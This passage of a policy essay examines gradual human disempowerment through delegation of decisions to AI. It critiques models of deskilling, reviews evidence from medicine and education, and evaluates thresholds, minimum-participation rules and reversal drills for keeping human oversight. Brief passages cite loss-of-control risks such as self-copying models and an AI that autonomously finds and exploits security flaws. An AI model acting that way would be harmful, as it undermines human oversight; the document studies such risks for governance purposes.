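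For any K below 1, the equations have two stable states. In one, people have full capability and delegate nothing. In the other, they have no capability and delegate everything. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. With K at 0.9, starting from a capability of 0.8 and 10 per cent delegation leads to complete dependence. But if people start at 0.95 and delegate only 2 per cent, their advantage over the same AI outweighs the social pressure, so they delegate less and less and their capability rises towards 1.

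*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) found a similar pattern with different equations and proved that the boundary exists. When the AI has its default skill of 0.5 and the learner has the same skill, the boundary is at one-third delegation. A learner who starts by delegating 30 per cent of her tasks eventually becomes fully skilled, but one who starts at 40 per cent ends up with no skill. If the AI and the learner both have a skill of 0.8, the boundary is at 11 per cent. A better AI therefore makes it easier to fall into dependence, and the problem can also go unnoticed for longer because the learner's results look good in the meantime.

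In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the point of no return appears only if the learner keeps adjusting how much she delegates according to whether she or the AI does better. If delegation stays fixed at 40 per cent, she still loses a lot of skill, but her skill settles at about 0.43 whatever its starting point between 0 and 1. They present the model as a description of possible patterns, not as a calibrated account of real people.

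### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues report a critical threshold, K*, at an AI capability (K) of about 0.85. They found it by simulating 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness and an occasional AI failure. They ran the simulation 50 times for each of 50 values of K and looked for the point where final human capability fell most steeply. They didn't derive the threshold from the equations, in which the independent state disappears only when K reaches 1.

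| AI capability, K | Final human capability, H |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The fall is steep. Park and colleagues explain that random fluctuations push people across the boundary before K reaches 1, and that changing rates such as those of learning and forgetting moves the threshold only between about 0.82 and 0.92. But the simulated people all start with a capability close to 0.8, just below the supposed threshold of 0.85. Because the starting point determines which side of the boundary people are on, a more skilled population would have a higher threshold. The 0.85 figure therefore partly reflects an assumption about how skilled people were before the AI arrived.

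To compare K with real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI models' scores on four tests by those of human experts. The tests cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, averaged 0.86, so on this scale the world passed the threshold more than three years ago. A lower estimate of GPT-4's result in the American bar exam would reduce its average to 0.83, just under the threshold. By 2025, however, GPT-4.1 had reached 0.96, and a similar correction would not bring it below the threshold.

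Park and colleagues treat these values as upper bounds, because tests may exaggerate what AI can do in practice. They could also reply that skills take time to disappear. But a step in the simulation has no fixed length in days or years, so the model doesn't predict when anyone should have noticed a collapse, which makes the threshold hard to refute.

### What a day of practice would save

The paper's most practical claim is that requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI, or one day in five, preserves 92 per cent more capability. But the baseline is very low. With K at 0.9, capability ends at 0.159 without the rule and 0.305 with it, so people who started at 0.8 would still lose more than 60 per cent of their capability. Park and colleagues say in their introduction that such a rule preserves "the majority of human capability", which their own figures contradict. Even working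 without AI two days in five would leave capability at only 0.528.

Park and colleagues' claim that the loss is practically irreversible has a similar problem. They calculate that people who start from zero, with the AI gone, would need about 2,000 time units to reach a capability of 0.5, but their equation gives about 92. They seem to have ignored that people learn faster once they know something. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same value of ε.

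Ninety-two units is less than half the length of the simulation, and about as long as people who delegate everything would take to fall from 0.8 to 0.05. In this model, people can relearn a skill roughly as fast as they lost it, provided they stop delegating. They stay dependent because the AI's better performance always gives them a reason to keep delegating. A law or an employer could in principle remove that reason, but the model has no courts, managers or voters. It covers only whether people could do a task, not whether anyone has the authority to give it back to them.

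### Data that fit without testing the threshold

Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots, calculating each rate from a single observed decline. The doctors, for example, found 21 per cent fewer growths after 12 weeks, which gives a rate of 0.02 a week. A decline of 50 per cent would have fitted equally well, with a rate of 0.058. The researchers acknowledge that these fits have "zero degrees of freedom", meaning that no result could have contradicted them.

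Their larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds. For 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, the model explains 95 per cent of the variation in scores with three parameters. But it uses each country's rate of internet adoption in place of delegation to AI. Many other things changed in those schools, and Park and colleagues accept that the fit doesn't establish a cause.

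The fit also uses only the equation for human capability and takes delegation as an external input. With delegation set this way, the model has one stable state and no boundary, as in Huang and Vishnoi's case of fixed delegation, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence of a threshold. Park and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, and they call K* a hypothesis.

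### Doctors after a period with AI

The finding about doctors comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The centres had introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

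This result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and three months is a short time. But nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain part of the decline. The Polish researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it, as HMP Global Learning Network reported.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find such a decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

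| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software clearly helped only the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. They could have missed a modest loss, because some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period. Those doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden some damage.

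Pedersen and colleagues note that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline may therefore fade once the AI is gone. It would still harm patients in the meantime, but it would be reversible.

Other evidence is also fairly reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a medical journal editorial, discusses a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues. Detection without AI didn't decline, and the doctors who were already good at it improved. However, some of the researchers had helped develop the software. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors and found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees'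 later colonoscopies. None of these studies followed doctors who had used AI for a whole career or who had never learned to work without it.

### Students who never learn the skill

Failing to learn a skill may matter more in the long run than losing one, as in the example above, where the housing office died out for lack of new officers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how students learn with GPT-4. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in three groups. One group had a tool much like the ordinary ChatGPT, another had a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and the third had only its usual materials.

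During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary tool and 127 per cent higher with the tutor. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary tool did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had AI. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the ordinary tool as a crutch.

The 17 per cent is a difference between groups, though Park and colleagues treat it as a decline in capability over four sessions. The students who used the tool may have known more at the end than at the beginning, but less than they would have known without it, so the experiment provides little evidence about forgetting.

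The tutor's effect suggests that design matters a great deal. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 participants in which help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for people who got no help. A model in which all delegation reduces practice can't represent a tool that improves how people practise.

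### A reversibility threshold for institutions

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which institutions can't restore human capacity through their normal processes. A government past this threshold could be unable to rebuild a ministry even if it had plenty of skilled citizens. Rebuilding would still be physically possible, but it would cost so much, for so long, that an institution comparing this with the price of using AI would never choose it. The threshold would depend on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions have delegated, and which parts of them have lost capacity. The paper gives no value for the threshold and calls finding one a key research question.

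The definition is weaker than a point of no return, because a society can abandon its normal processes. In a war, for example, governments pay for things they would normally reject as too expensive. But most delegations will never cause such an emergency, so the weaker threshold may be the one that matters in practice.

Sahoo also simulates the decline of institutional capacity, C, from one year to the next:

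C next year = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if nobody uses the capacity)

In the simulation, D is the share of decisions about resources that AI makes without human deliberation. The two rates come from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and skills that people stopped using. Simulated institutions reach an "irreversibility threshold" after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years with slower rates and 8 to 12 years with faster ones.

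The equation has no term for recovery, so capacity can never rise. It describes a steady decline, and the date of the point of no return depends on where one sets the threshold. If institutions delegate everything and never use their own capacity, they lose 17 per cent of it a year. If they could no longer recover after losing half, they would reach the point of no return in about four years. If they could still rebuild from as little as 5 per cent of their original capacity, they would reach it in about 16 years.

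Sahoo cites the American federal budget as supporting evidence and says that spending on prevention fell from 150 billion dollars in 2007 (86 per cent of the total) to 92 billion in 2024 (52 per cent). These figures imply total federal spending of about 175 billion dollars in both years, but the government actually spent trillions. Until someone explains the difference, the comparison does not support the simulated dates.

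### Exam grades taken back in four days

Two governments have withdrawn large automated systems after public failures. In England, the government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated the grade each student would have got and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then adjusted the grades with a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results. This could make it very hard for a brilliant student to get a top grade at a school where nobody had recently got one.

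On 13 August, students received their A-level results, which decide university places. The model had lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades. Students protested outside the education ministry, head teachers and members of the governing party objected, and lawyers prepared challenges. Scotland had abandoned its own adjusted grades on 11 August. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual gave in and let students have their teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

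The reversal took four days because teachers had already graded every student. Schools had submitted those grades as an input to the model, so officials only had to use them in place of the model's. If the software had worked from past results alone, schools would have had to assess hundreds of thousands of students in late summer, just before universities started.

Returning the decision to human judgement did not necessarily make the grades accurate. The share of top grades, A or A*, rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent. By then, some students had already lost their places at the universities they wanted.

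### Three years of Robodebt

Australia took much longer to stop Robodebt, a scheme to recover welfare overpayments that began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. Software compared benefit payments with tax records and spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. Like the housing office's division by twelve, this made people appear to have income in periods when they had earned nothing. The government used these averages to demand money from more than 400,000 people.

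Officials had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before. Journalists and welfare groups were criticising the scheme by early 2017. That March, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals decided that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, the decision was not published, and the scheme continued for everyone else. A royal commission later found that officials had received legal advice as early as 2014 that cast doubt on the method.

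A court case forced the change more than three years after the scheme's expansion. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, whose debt was based on averaging. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone, and later that month the Federal Court declared her debt invalid, with the government's agreement. In May 2020 the government announced refunds of about 720 million dollars, most of which it paid later.

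In 2017 the tribunal member had the skill to work out a claim correctly, but his decisions helped only the people whose cases he heard and couldn't stop the program. *Who Can Change Course?* describes this gap between a good challenge and a change of practice. Reversing the scheme took lawyers with public funding, a court that could bind the government, and ministers who still had the power to end it.

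Visibility probably explains much of the difference in speed. English students got their results on the same morning, knew that their teachers had also given them grades, and had a few days to save their university places. Australians got their letters one at a time, often about jobs they barely remembered, and many assumed they owed the money. Both systems also made glaring mistakes within a few years. But if a program decides well for two decades, nobody has a reason to protest, and by the time it fails, the people who could have taken over its decisions may have retired.

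## Choosing a threshold for policy

A government that wants to act before its last experienced officers retire needs a rule about when to do so. People often call such a rule a threshold, but they also use the word for a change in the world and for the point where a description stops being true. A proposal that switches between these meanings can sound more scientific than it is.

### A lake, a heap and a voting age

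Suppose farms are slowly filling a shallow lake with phosphorus. Eventually the people who live beside it will call it polluted. That is a boundary of meaning, and they could disagree about it even with the same measurements. The lake may also have a tipping point, a phosphorus level beyond which algae take over and stay even if the farms cut back a little. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) describes a tipping point as a point where a small change can have a large, abrupt and self-perpetuating effect that is hard to reverse. The water authority may also set a policy threshold, such as a phosphorus level above which farms have to use less fertiliser. It can choose any level, but it would be foolish to choose the tipping point itself.

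For delegated decisions, the boundary of meaning is the point at which we would stop saying that humans decide. The tipping point is when humans can no longer take the decisions back, and the policy threshold is the value of an indicator at which a rule requires someone to act. These points can be far apart. For example, people might keep saying for decades that humans decide, even though taking the decisions back became impossible in the first decade.

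The point at which "humans decide" stops being true is vague, and philosophers have puzzled over this kind of vagueness since ancient Greece. In the sorites puzzle, 10,000 grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Applying that rule 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Likewise, humans clearly decide in a ministry where people make all 10,000 decisions a year, and handing one more decision to software never seems to change that. By the same reasoning, humans would still decide when software makes all the decisions but one. Some philosophers reply that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. Others reply that a word like "heap" can be true to a degree.

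A limit on delegation can be justified even if its exact position is somewhat arbitrary, as the voting age is. Nobody becomes fit to vote overnight on an eighteenth birthday, but the line has to fall somewhere between four-year-olds, who clearly shouldn't vote, and forty-year-olds, who clearly should. Most countries have chosen 18, Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007, and neither choice is a mistake about what "mature" means. An age limit is also easy to apply, because anyone can check a date of birth. Testing each person's maturity would follow the concept more closely, but it would give officials a great deal of discretion. Registrars in the American South used that kind of discretion in literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

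A precise rule can therefore be reasonable even if its exact value isn't uniquely right. But a threshold for delegation is harder to set than a voting age, because an indicator of effective oversight is much harder to check than a person's age, and people disagree even about extreme cases, such as a contented society that machines run entirely.

### Thresholds that count deaths

Risk managers usually combine how likely an outcome is with how severe it would be, so they need a scale of severity. Research on global catastrophes often starts by counting deaths. Arnscheidt and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being worldwide. They suggest the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity, more than 800 million people today, as a "non-prescriptive anchoring point". If the decisions of every parliament, court and central bank passed permanently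 to machines and nobody died, the severity measured in deaths would be zero, and so would the product of severity and probability, however likely the loss was.

The mention of well-being helps a little, because it covers people who have lost their influence and are miserable, though not those who have lost it and are contented. Researchers can also use the wider term "existential risk", which includes catastrophes they judge to be about as bad as extinction. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that even defining this term requires value judgements, and they avoid it in their article.

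The definition in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) includes several million deaths, but also "severe disruption to the social and political global order", so a loss of human influence could meet it without anyone dying. A violent struggle over automated government would qualify. It is less clear whether the peaceful version that worries Kulveit and colleagues would, since elections continue in it, crime falls and nothing looks disrupted. Apollo Research's scale, which relies on economic damage, has a similar gap. Giving lost influence its own scale seems much more honest than trying to convert it into an equivalent number of deaths.

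### Thresholds on what a model can do

AI developers mostly set their thresholds on capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would need. The company promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It substantially changed the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

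OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* ties both to specific commitments. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to strengthen its safeguards. This case has all the parts a policy threshold needs: a test, a cutoff, a duty and a company that must carry it out.

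Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, not on how many decisions people delegate to it. Astra would therefore get the same result whether nobody used it or it ran every ministry in the country.

OpenAI's risk framework would probably exclude gradual disempowerment, because it has no accepted measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable is sensible for a company, which can only enforce a limit it can test. OpenAI also keeps a list of research categories for dangers that don't qualify yet, such as long-range autonomy. It handles persuasion outside the framework, partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. That may be the better approach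 for elections, because it limits a use directly.

### Slow harm in the intolerable-risk proposals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers advice on how to define them. The first draft covered only dangerous capabilities. The researchers widened it after workshops with outside experts, because they had come to see the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains as the most likely source of insidious harm. They now want thresholds to cover small harms that compound as well as single catastrophes, and they count "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" among the intolerable risks.

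For harm on the scale of a whole society, they propose that researchers and civil society assess how severe it is, governments set the acceptable level, and developers keep their models below it. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer might have to stop work on it. If the harm builds up slowly through use, a regulator might instead restrict the model in certain areas or demand countermeasures.

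The thresholds they recommend cover less than their definition does. Under loss of human oversight, they list models that can copy themselves, carry out open-ended machine-learning research or help to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Under socioeconomic disruption, they list systems that could displace a substantial number of jobs without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups "impoverished with no means to subsist". A system that left people living well on a basic income but with no say in anything would not cross this threshold. Their examples also use letters where a regulator would need numbers, such as AI research that speeds up by "y%" and makes loss of control "z%" more likely, though this at least acknowledges how little anyone knows.

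Their advice on discrimination comes closer to a working threshold for slow harm. They recommend regular audits that compare outcomes between groups, and say that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. Repeated audits can reveal effects that add up over years. But these audits rely on comparing groups, and there is no equally obvious comparison for judging whether a country has delegated too much.

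### No event and no culprit

Chin models each catastrophic risk as a path from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Displacement might take thirty years, so it is only very loosely an event.

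Chin describes this risk as unintended and non-linear, with many agents involved and no single defining event. Developers can do little about it early on, because the capabilities that lead to displacement are the ones people want. Most of the effort to reduce the risk has to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. Chin cites as a precedent the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour and almost a trillion dollars in market value briefly disappeared. Automated trading had spread for years before the crash. The comparison works for sudden results of slow adoption, but the crash gave investigators a date and a set of orders to examine. A country that gradually lost its say over its own affairs might never have a single event like that to investigate.

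A policy threshold needs someone responsible for acting on it. For delegation, this should usually be the organisation that uses the system, because a developer can't know, for example, how carefully each town checks its housing claims. A national limit would also have to be divided among organisations, much as governments divide up permits to emit carbon. Otherwise the country could comply even if one agency automated almost all its decisions. Suppose ten agencies of equal size have a joint limit of 80 per cent on automated decisions. If nine automate 75 per cent and one automates 95 per cent, the average is 77 per cent, which is within the limit.

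### Too early to convince, too late to help

Nobody knows where the tipping point is for any real institution, and the 0.85 in the model by Park and colleagues is only a hypothesis. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues propose simulating particular institutions, for instance to find how many AI-written comments would make a public consultation uninformative. This could narrow the range of plausible thresholds for a single procedure, though they accept that simulated citizens inherit the biases of the language models used to simulate them.

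Until then, setting any limit means deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose experts think the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere between 70 and 100 per cent delegation. A limit of 80 per cent then leaves a one-in-three chance that an agency passes the tipping point before it reaches the limit. A limit of 70 per cent removes that chance, but the country gives up more of the benefits of automation. Research could improve the experts' range, but it wouldn't settle which limit to choose.

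The limit also has to leave time to react:

margin = yearly rise in delegation × years needed to respond

If delegation rises by four percentage points a year and the government needs four years to notice, pass a law and train staff, the policy threshold should be 16 points below the suspected tipping point. For a tipping point of 90 per cent, that means a threshold of 74 per cent. Four years is a reasonable assumption, since Australia took almost three to change course on Robodebt after the first public criticism.

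At 74 per cent, however, the services may be running well, and a minister who halts the programme will look ridiculous. If she waits until the damage is obvious, perhaps at 88 per cent, she has six months left. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. While a technology is easy to change, people can't foresee the need to change it, and by the time they see the need, change has become expensive.

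A partial solution is to require milder measures when the evidence is weak. Raman and colleagues note that crossing a threshold need not always stop development or deployment and may instead trigger closer risk management. At 74 per cent, a ministry might only have to keep a core of trained staff and record where its options come from. A freeze on further delegation could follow at 80 per cent. The minister needs less evidence to defend a training budget than to justify shutting down a popular service.

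### A reviewer for appearances

When consequences depend on a number, people change their behaviour to get a favourable one. Many French labour rules begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many firms just below that size. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose "Institutional Safety Levels" for courts, agencies and legislatures, under which certain uses of AI automatically trigger safeguards. For example, once a court goes from using AI to draft internal memos to using it to recommend bail or sentences, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records of the system's reasoning, provide a route of appeal and have a human sign off. The human sign-off is the weakest of these safeguards, because the easiest way to comply is to appoint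 a reviewer who has 400 files a day and signs them all. Disclosure and appeals are harder to fake, since outsiders can notice when they are missing.

Better measures of oversight are often harder to agree on. Raman and colleagues want a threshold to be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has breached it. Two inspectors will agree on whether a file has a signature, but they may well disagree on whether the person who signed it would have caught an error. The measures that are easiest to agree on are often also the easiest to game, so a regulator has to accept some disagreement to get a measure worth having.

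### How much delegation is good, and who may say

The United Arab Emirates, with its target of 50 per cent, in effect treats too little delegation as the failure. Its government could defend this even to someone who worries about errors. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year, and a program would get 1 per cent of them wrong while officers working alone would get 3 per cent wrong. A rule that reserves 2,000 of the decisions for officers would then lead to 40 more mistakes a year, each affecting a person. One can still support the rule despite these mistakes, because it keeps officers in practice.

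Others would not intervene. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues discuss the view, which they trace to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that societies adapt better through changing norms and markets than through central design, as they did with the printing press. They reply that societies may now have years rather than decades to adapt, and that AI could weaken the political capacity that adaptation depends on. The first reply is a guess about speed, but the second is more serious because it would apply even if AI spread slowly.

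Companies are poorly placed to settle such a disagreement, and they can change their own thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework while its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said it was tightening its safeguards, and the new version may well be stricter, but the company could still change the new thresholds when its models reached them. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts wanted third parties to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They add that tolerance for risk differs between countries, partly because a poor country may be unable to repair damage that a rich one could.

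Experts can estimate how quickly an office would lose its skills, but they have no special authority over how much say citizens should want. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore want the public to help set the thresholds. They describe how Taiwan convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 virtual rooms in 2024 to address deepfake advertisements. The assembly favoured making platforms liable, parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and advertisements impersonating public figures fell by 94 per cent within a year. An AI system combined the citizens' proposals on the day they met. An assembly on delegation would have to consider this use of AI, since it could allow agenda control.

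### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle an outcome. These would apply in high-stakes domains such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, and each minimum would reflect what the domain needs for legitimacy and reversibility. They also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of coalitions as a dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

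Setting minimums by domain avoids the false precision of one percentage for everything. They might look like this:

| Domain | A possible minimum |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No launch without a human decision |
| Criminal sentences | A judge decides, and could do so without the software |
| Electricity grid | Software may act alone for minutes; engineers can take over within hours |
| Parking permits | A person hears appeals |

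The minimum for nuclear weapons gives people a veto, which only lets them block an action. The minimum for criminal sentences also lets a judge act if the software fails or recommends a different sentence. A regulator should say which minimum it wants, because a town committee can keep a human veto and still be unable to award a contract without its AI members.

Governments have already accepted something like a minimum for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. They didn't need a percentage, because such decisions are few and automating them would save little. Housing claims are different because there are many of them and automating them would save a lot.

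Requiring a human judge also guarantees little if the judge always follows the software. Automation in one domain can affect another, since a budget drafted by software may leave the court with too few judges to do more than follow the software's recommendations. Requirements for human participation therefore work best as a minimum for the most serious decisions, and they need some test of whether the people involved affect the outcome.

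### Limits on speed

A government could instead limit how fast delegation rises, for example to three percentage points a year in each agency. It would need to know how long it takes to respond to trouble, but not where the tipping point is. If it takes four years to respond, delegation could rise by no more than 12 percentage points between the first sign of trouble and the remedy.

Stock exchanges use limits of this kind. After the flash crash, American regulators introduced a five-minute pause in trading for any share whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The pause gave people time to find out whether the movement made sense, so the regulators didn't have to decide what any share was worth.

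But a speed limit that always takes last year as its baseline still allows a slow process to reach completion. At three points a year, an agency that starts at 10 per cent reaches 100 after 30 years without breaking the rule. Raman and colleagues warn of a similar problem in judging new AI models. If each developer shows only that its model adds little risk compared with models already available, the total risk can grow very large through steps that all look acceptable. A speed limit can also delay a good program for years in an office that makes very poor decisions by hand.

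The limit would be more useful if an agency could delegate another three points only after demonstrating that it could still take back what it had already delegated.

### Tests of taking a function back

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if the loss of human influence sped up. The most direct test is to switch the system off for a while. Britain's financial regulators have a related rule for banks, which must decide how much disruption to their important services is tolerable and show that they can stay within that limit. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly from fear that an enemy could disable satellite navigation.

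A housing office that receives 400 claims a day might still have ten officers who can each work one out in 15 minutes. Together they would manage 300 in a working day of seven and a half hours. A drill lasting one working week would leave a backlog of 500 claims, which the program would clear as soon as it was running again, and the office would probably declare the drill a success. But if the council wanted to take the decisions back permanently, the backlog would pass 12,000 within six months. Surviving an outage and taking back a function are different abilities, so whoever designs the test has to state which one it measures. To take back the function, the office would need about 14 officers, or a credible plan to train four more.

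Of all the proposals, this one measures what people fear losing. It doesn't require anyone to count decisions or agree on what "humans decide" means, and an agency that passes can delegate as much as it likes. It also gives organisations a reason to keep their skills rather than relabel their decisions.

Agencies could still cheat. An office might rest its best staff before an announced drill, so some drills should come without notice. Ten offices might all name the same retired officers as their emergency team, and each would pass if tested while the others' programs kept running, so a regulator would occasionally have to test several offices at once. Drills also delay tenants' real claims. And no drill shows whether a minister would agree to take a function back, which was the main obstacle in the Robodebt case. Some systems, such as automated trading across an economy, can't be switched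 off for a week as a test.

### A margin borrowed from earth science

Environmental scientists have dealt with uncertain tipping points for longer. In 2009 Johan Rockström and co-authors proposed nine "planetary boundaries" for processes such as climate change, biodiversity loss and the use of fresh water. For most of them, they chose a measurable quantity, estimated the range in which serious trouble might begin, and put the boundary at the cautious end. For carbon dioxide in the air, the range was 350 to 550 parts per million (later work lowered the upper end to 450), so they set the boundary at 350. They said explicitly that choosing a safe distance involves a judgement about risk, and they set boundaries even for processes with no known global tipping point.

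In a 2023 update, Katherine Richardson and co-authors found that humanity had crossed six of the nine boundaries, and the *Planetary Health Check* of 2025 added a seventh, ocean acidification. Carbon dioxide is now above 420 parts per million. Crossing a boundary in this framework means entering the zone of uncertainty, so these results don't mean that seven systems have collapsed.

The method would limit delegation to 70 per cent if experts thought trouble might begin anywhere between 70 and 100 per cent. Raman and colleagues recommend a similar margin for dangerous knowledge, such as a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. They would set the threshold for self-copying several levels before a model can copy itself.

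The comparison has limits. Climate scientists can study ice that formed hundreds of thousands of years ago, and they have a baseline in the relatively stable climate of the past 11,700 years. There is no similar record of societies that handed their decisions to automated systems. A margin is also easier to justify when the main sacrifice in staying below the line is money, whereas a cautious limit on delegation might lead to more wrong decisions by tired officers. A large margin would be hard to defend where the program is clearly better and people can easily take the function back.

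Scientists set the planetary boundaries, but no law obliges anyone to act when the world crosses one, and the world remains within only two of them. One of the two is the boundary for ozone depletion. In that case a binding treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, banned the harmful chemicals.

### 78 or 86 per cent

Suppose a government tells its agencies that at most 80 per cent of consequential decisions may go out without effective review. One agency makes 10,000 such decisions in a year. An eastern team reviews 1,400 of them, a western team reviews 800, and no person sees the other 7,800.

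The agency counts a review as effective if the reviewer has enough time, the relevant information, suitable training and the authority to change the outcome. Both teams have all of these on paper. An independent auditor counts a review as effective only if the team catches at least half of the errors she plants in its files. The eastern team catches 15 of 20 and the western team catches 8.

| | Decisions | Agency's coding | Auditor's coding |
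|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 7,800 | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Eastern team | 1,400 | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| Western team | 800 | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Share without effective review | | 78% | 86% |

Both codings are defensible. Under the agency's coding, managers know in advance what they have to provide, and a team can't fail through bad luck. The auditor's coding measures how well reviewers catch errors, which is the purpose of review. But 20 planted errors are a small sample. Catching 8 of them is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent, so the western team might meet the standard.

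If the rule already says how to measure effective review, the regulator should apply that definition, even if the result is inconvenient. If it doesn't, fining the agency under a definition chosen afterwards would be unfair, and clearing it would reward the looser reading. In either case, the regulator shouldn't average the figures to 82 per cent, because no definition produces that number. A workable policy would be to publish a short list of acceptable codings before the year begins, investigate when the figure under any of them exceeds the limit, and impose penalties only when the figures under all of them do.

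Here the regulator should freeze further automation while it investigates. Raman and colleagues similarly advise evaluators measuring the capabilities of models to collect a larger sample when the range of uncertainty overlaps the threshold. If the auditor plants 200 errors over the following months and the western team catches 80, its true catch rate is probably between 33 and 47 per cent. A team that misses most errors despite apparently having everything it needs must lack something, perhaps time. Those 800 reviews then no longer count under the agency's own coding, and both codings give 86 per cent.

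To get back to 80, the agency has to bring 600 decisions a year under effective review. At 15 minutes each, that takes 150 hours, or 20 working days for one officer, which is probably less time than it would take to dispute the eight-point shortfall in court.

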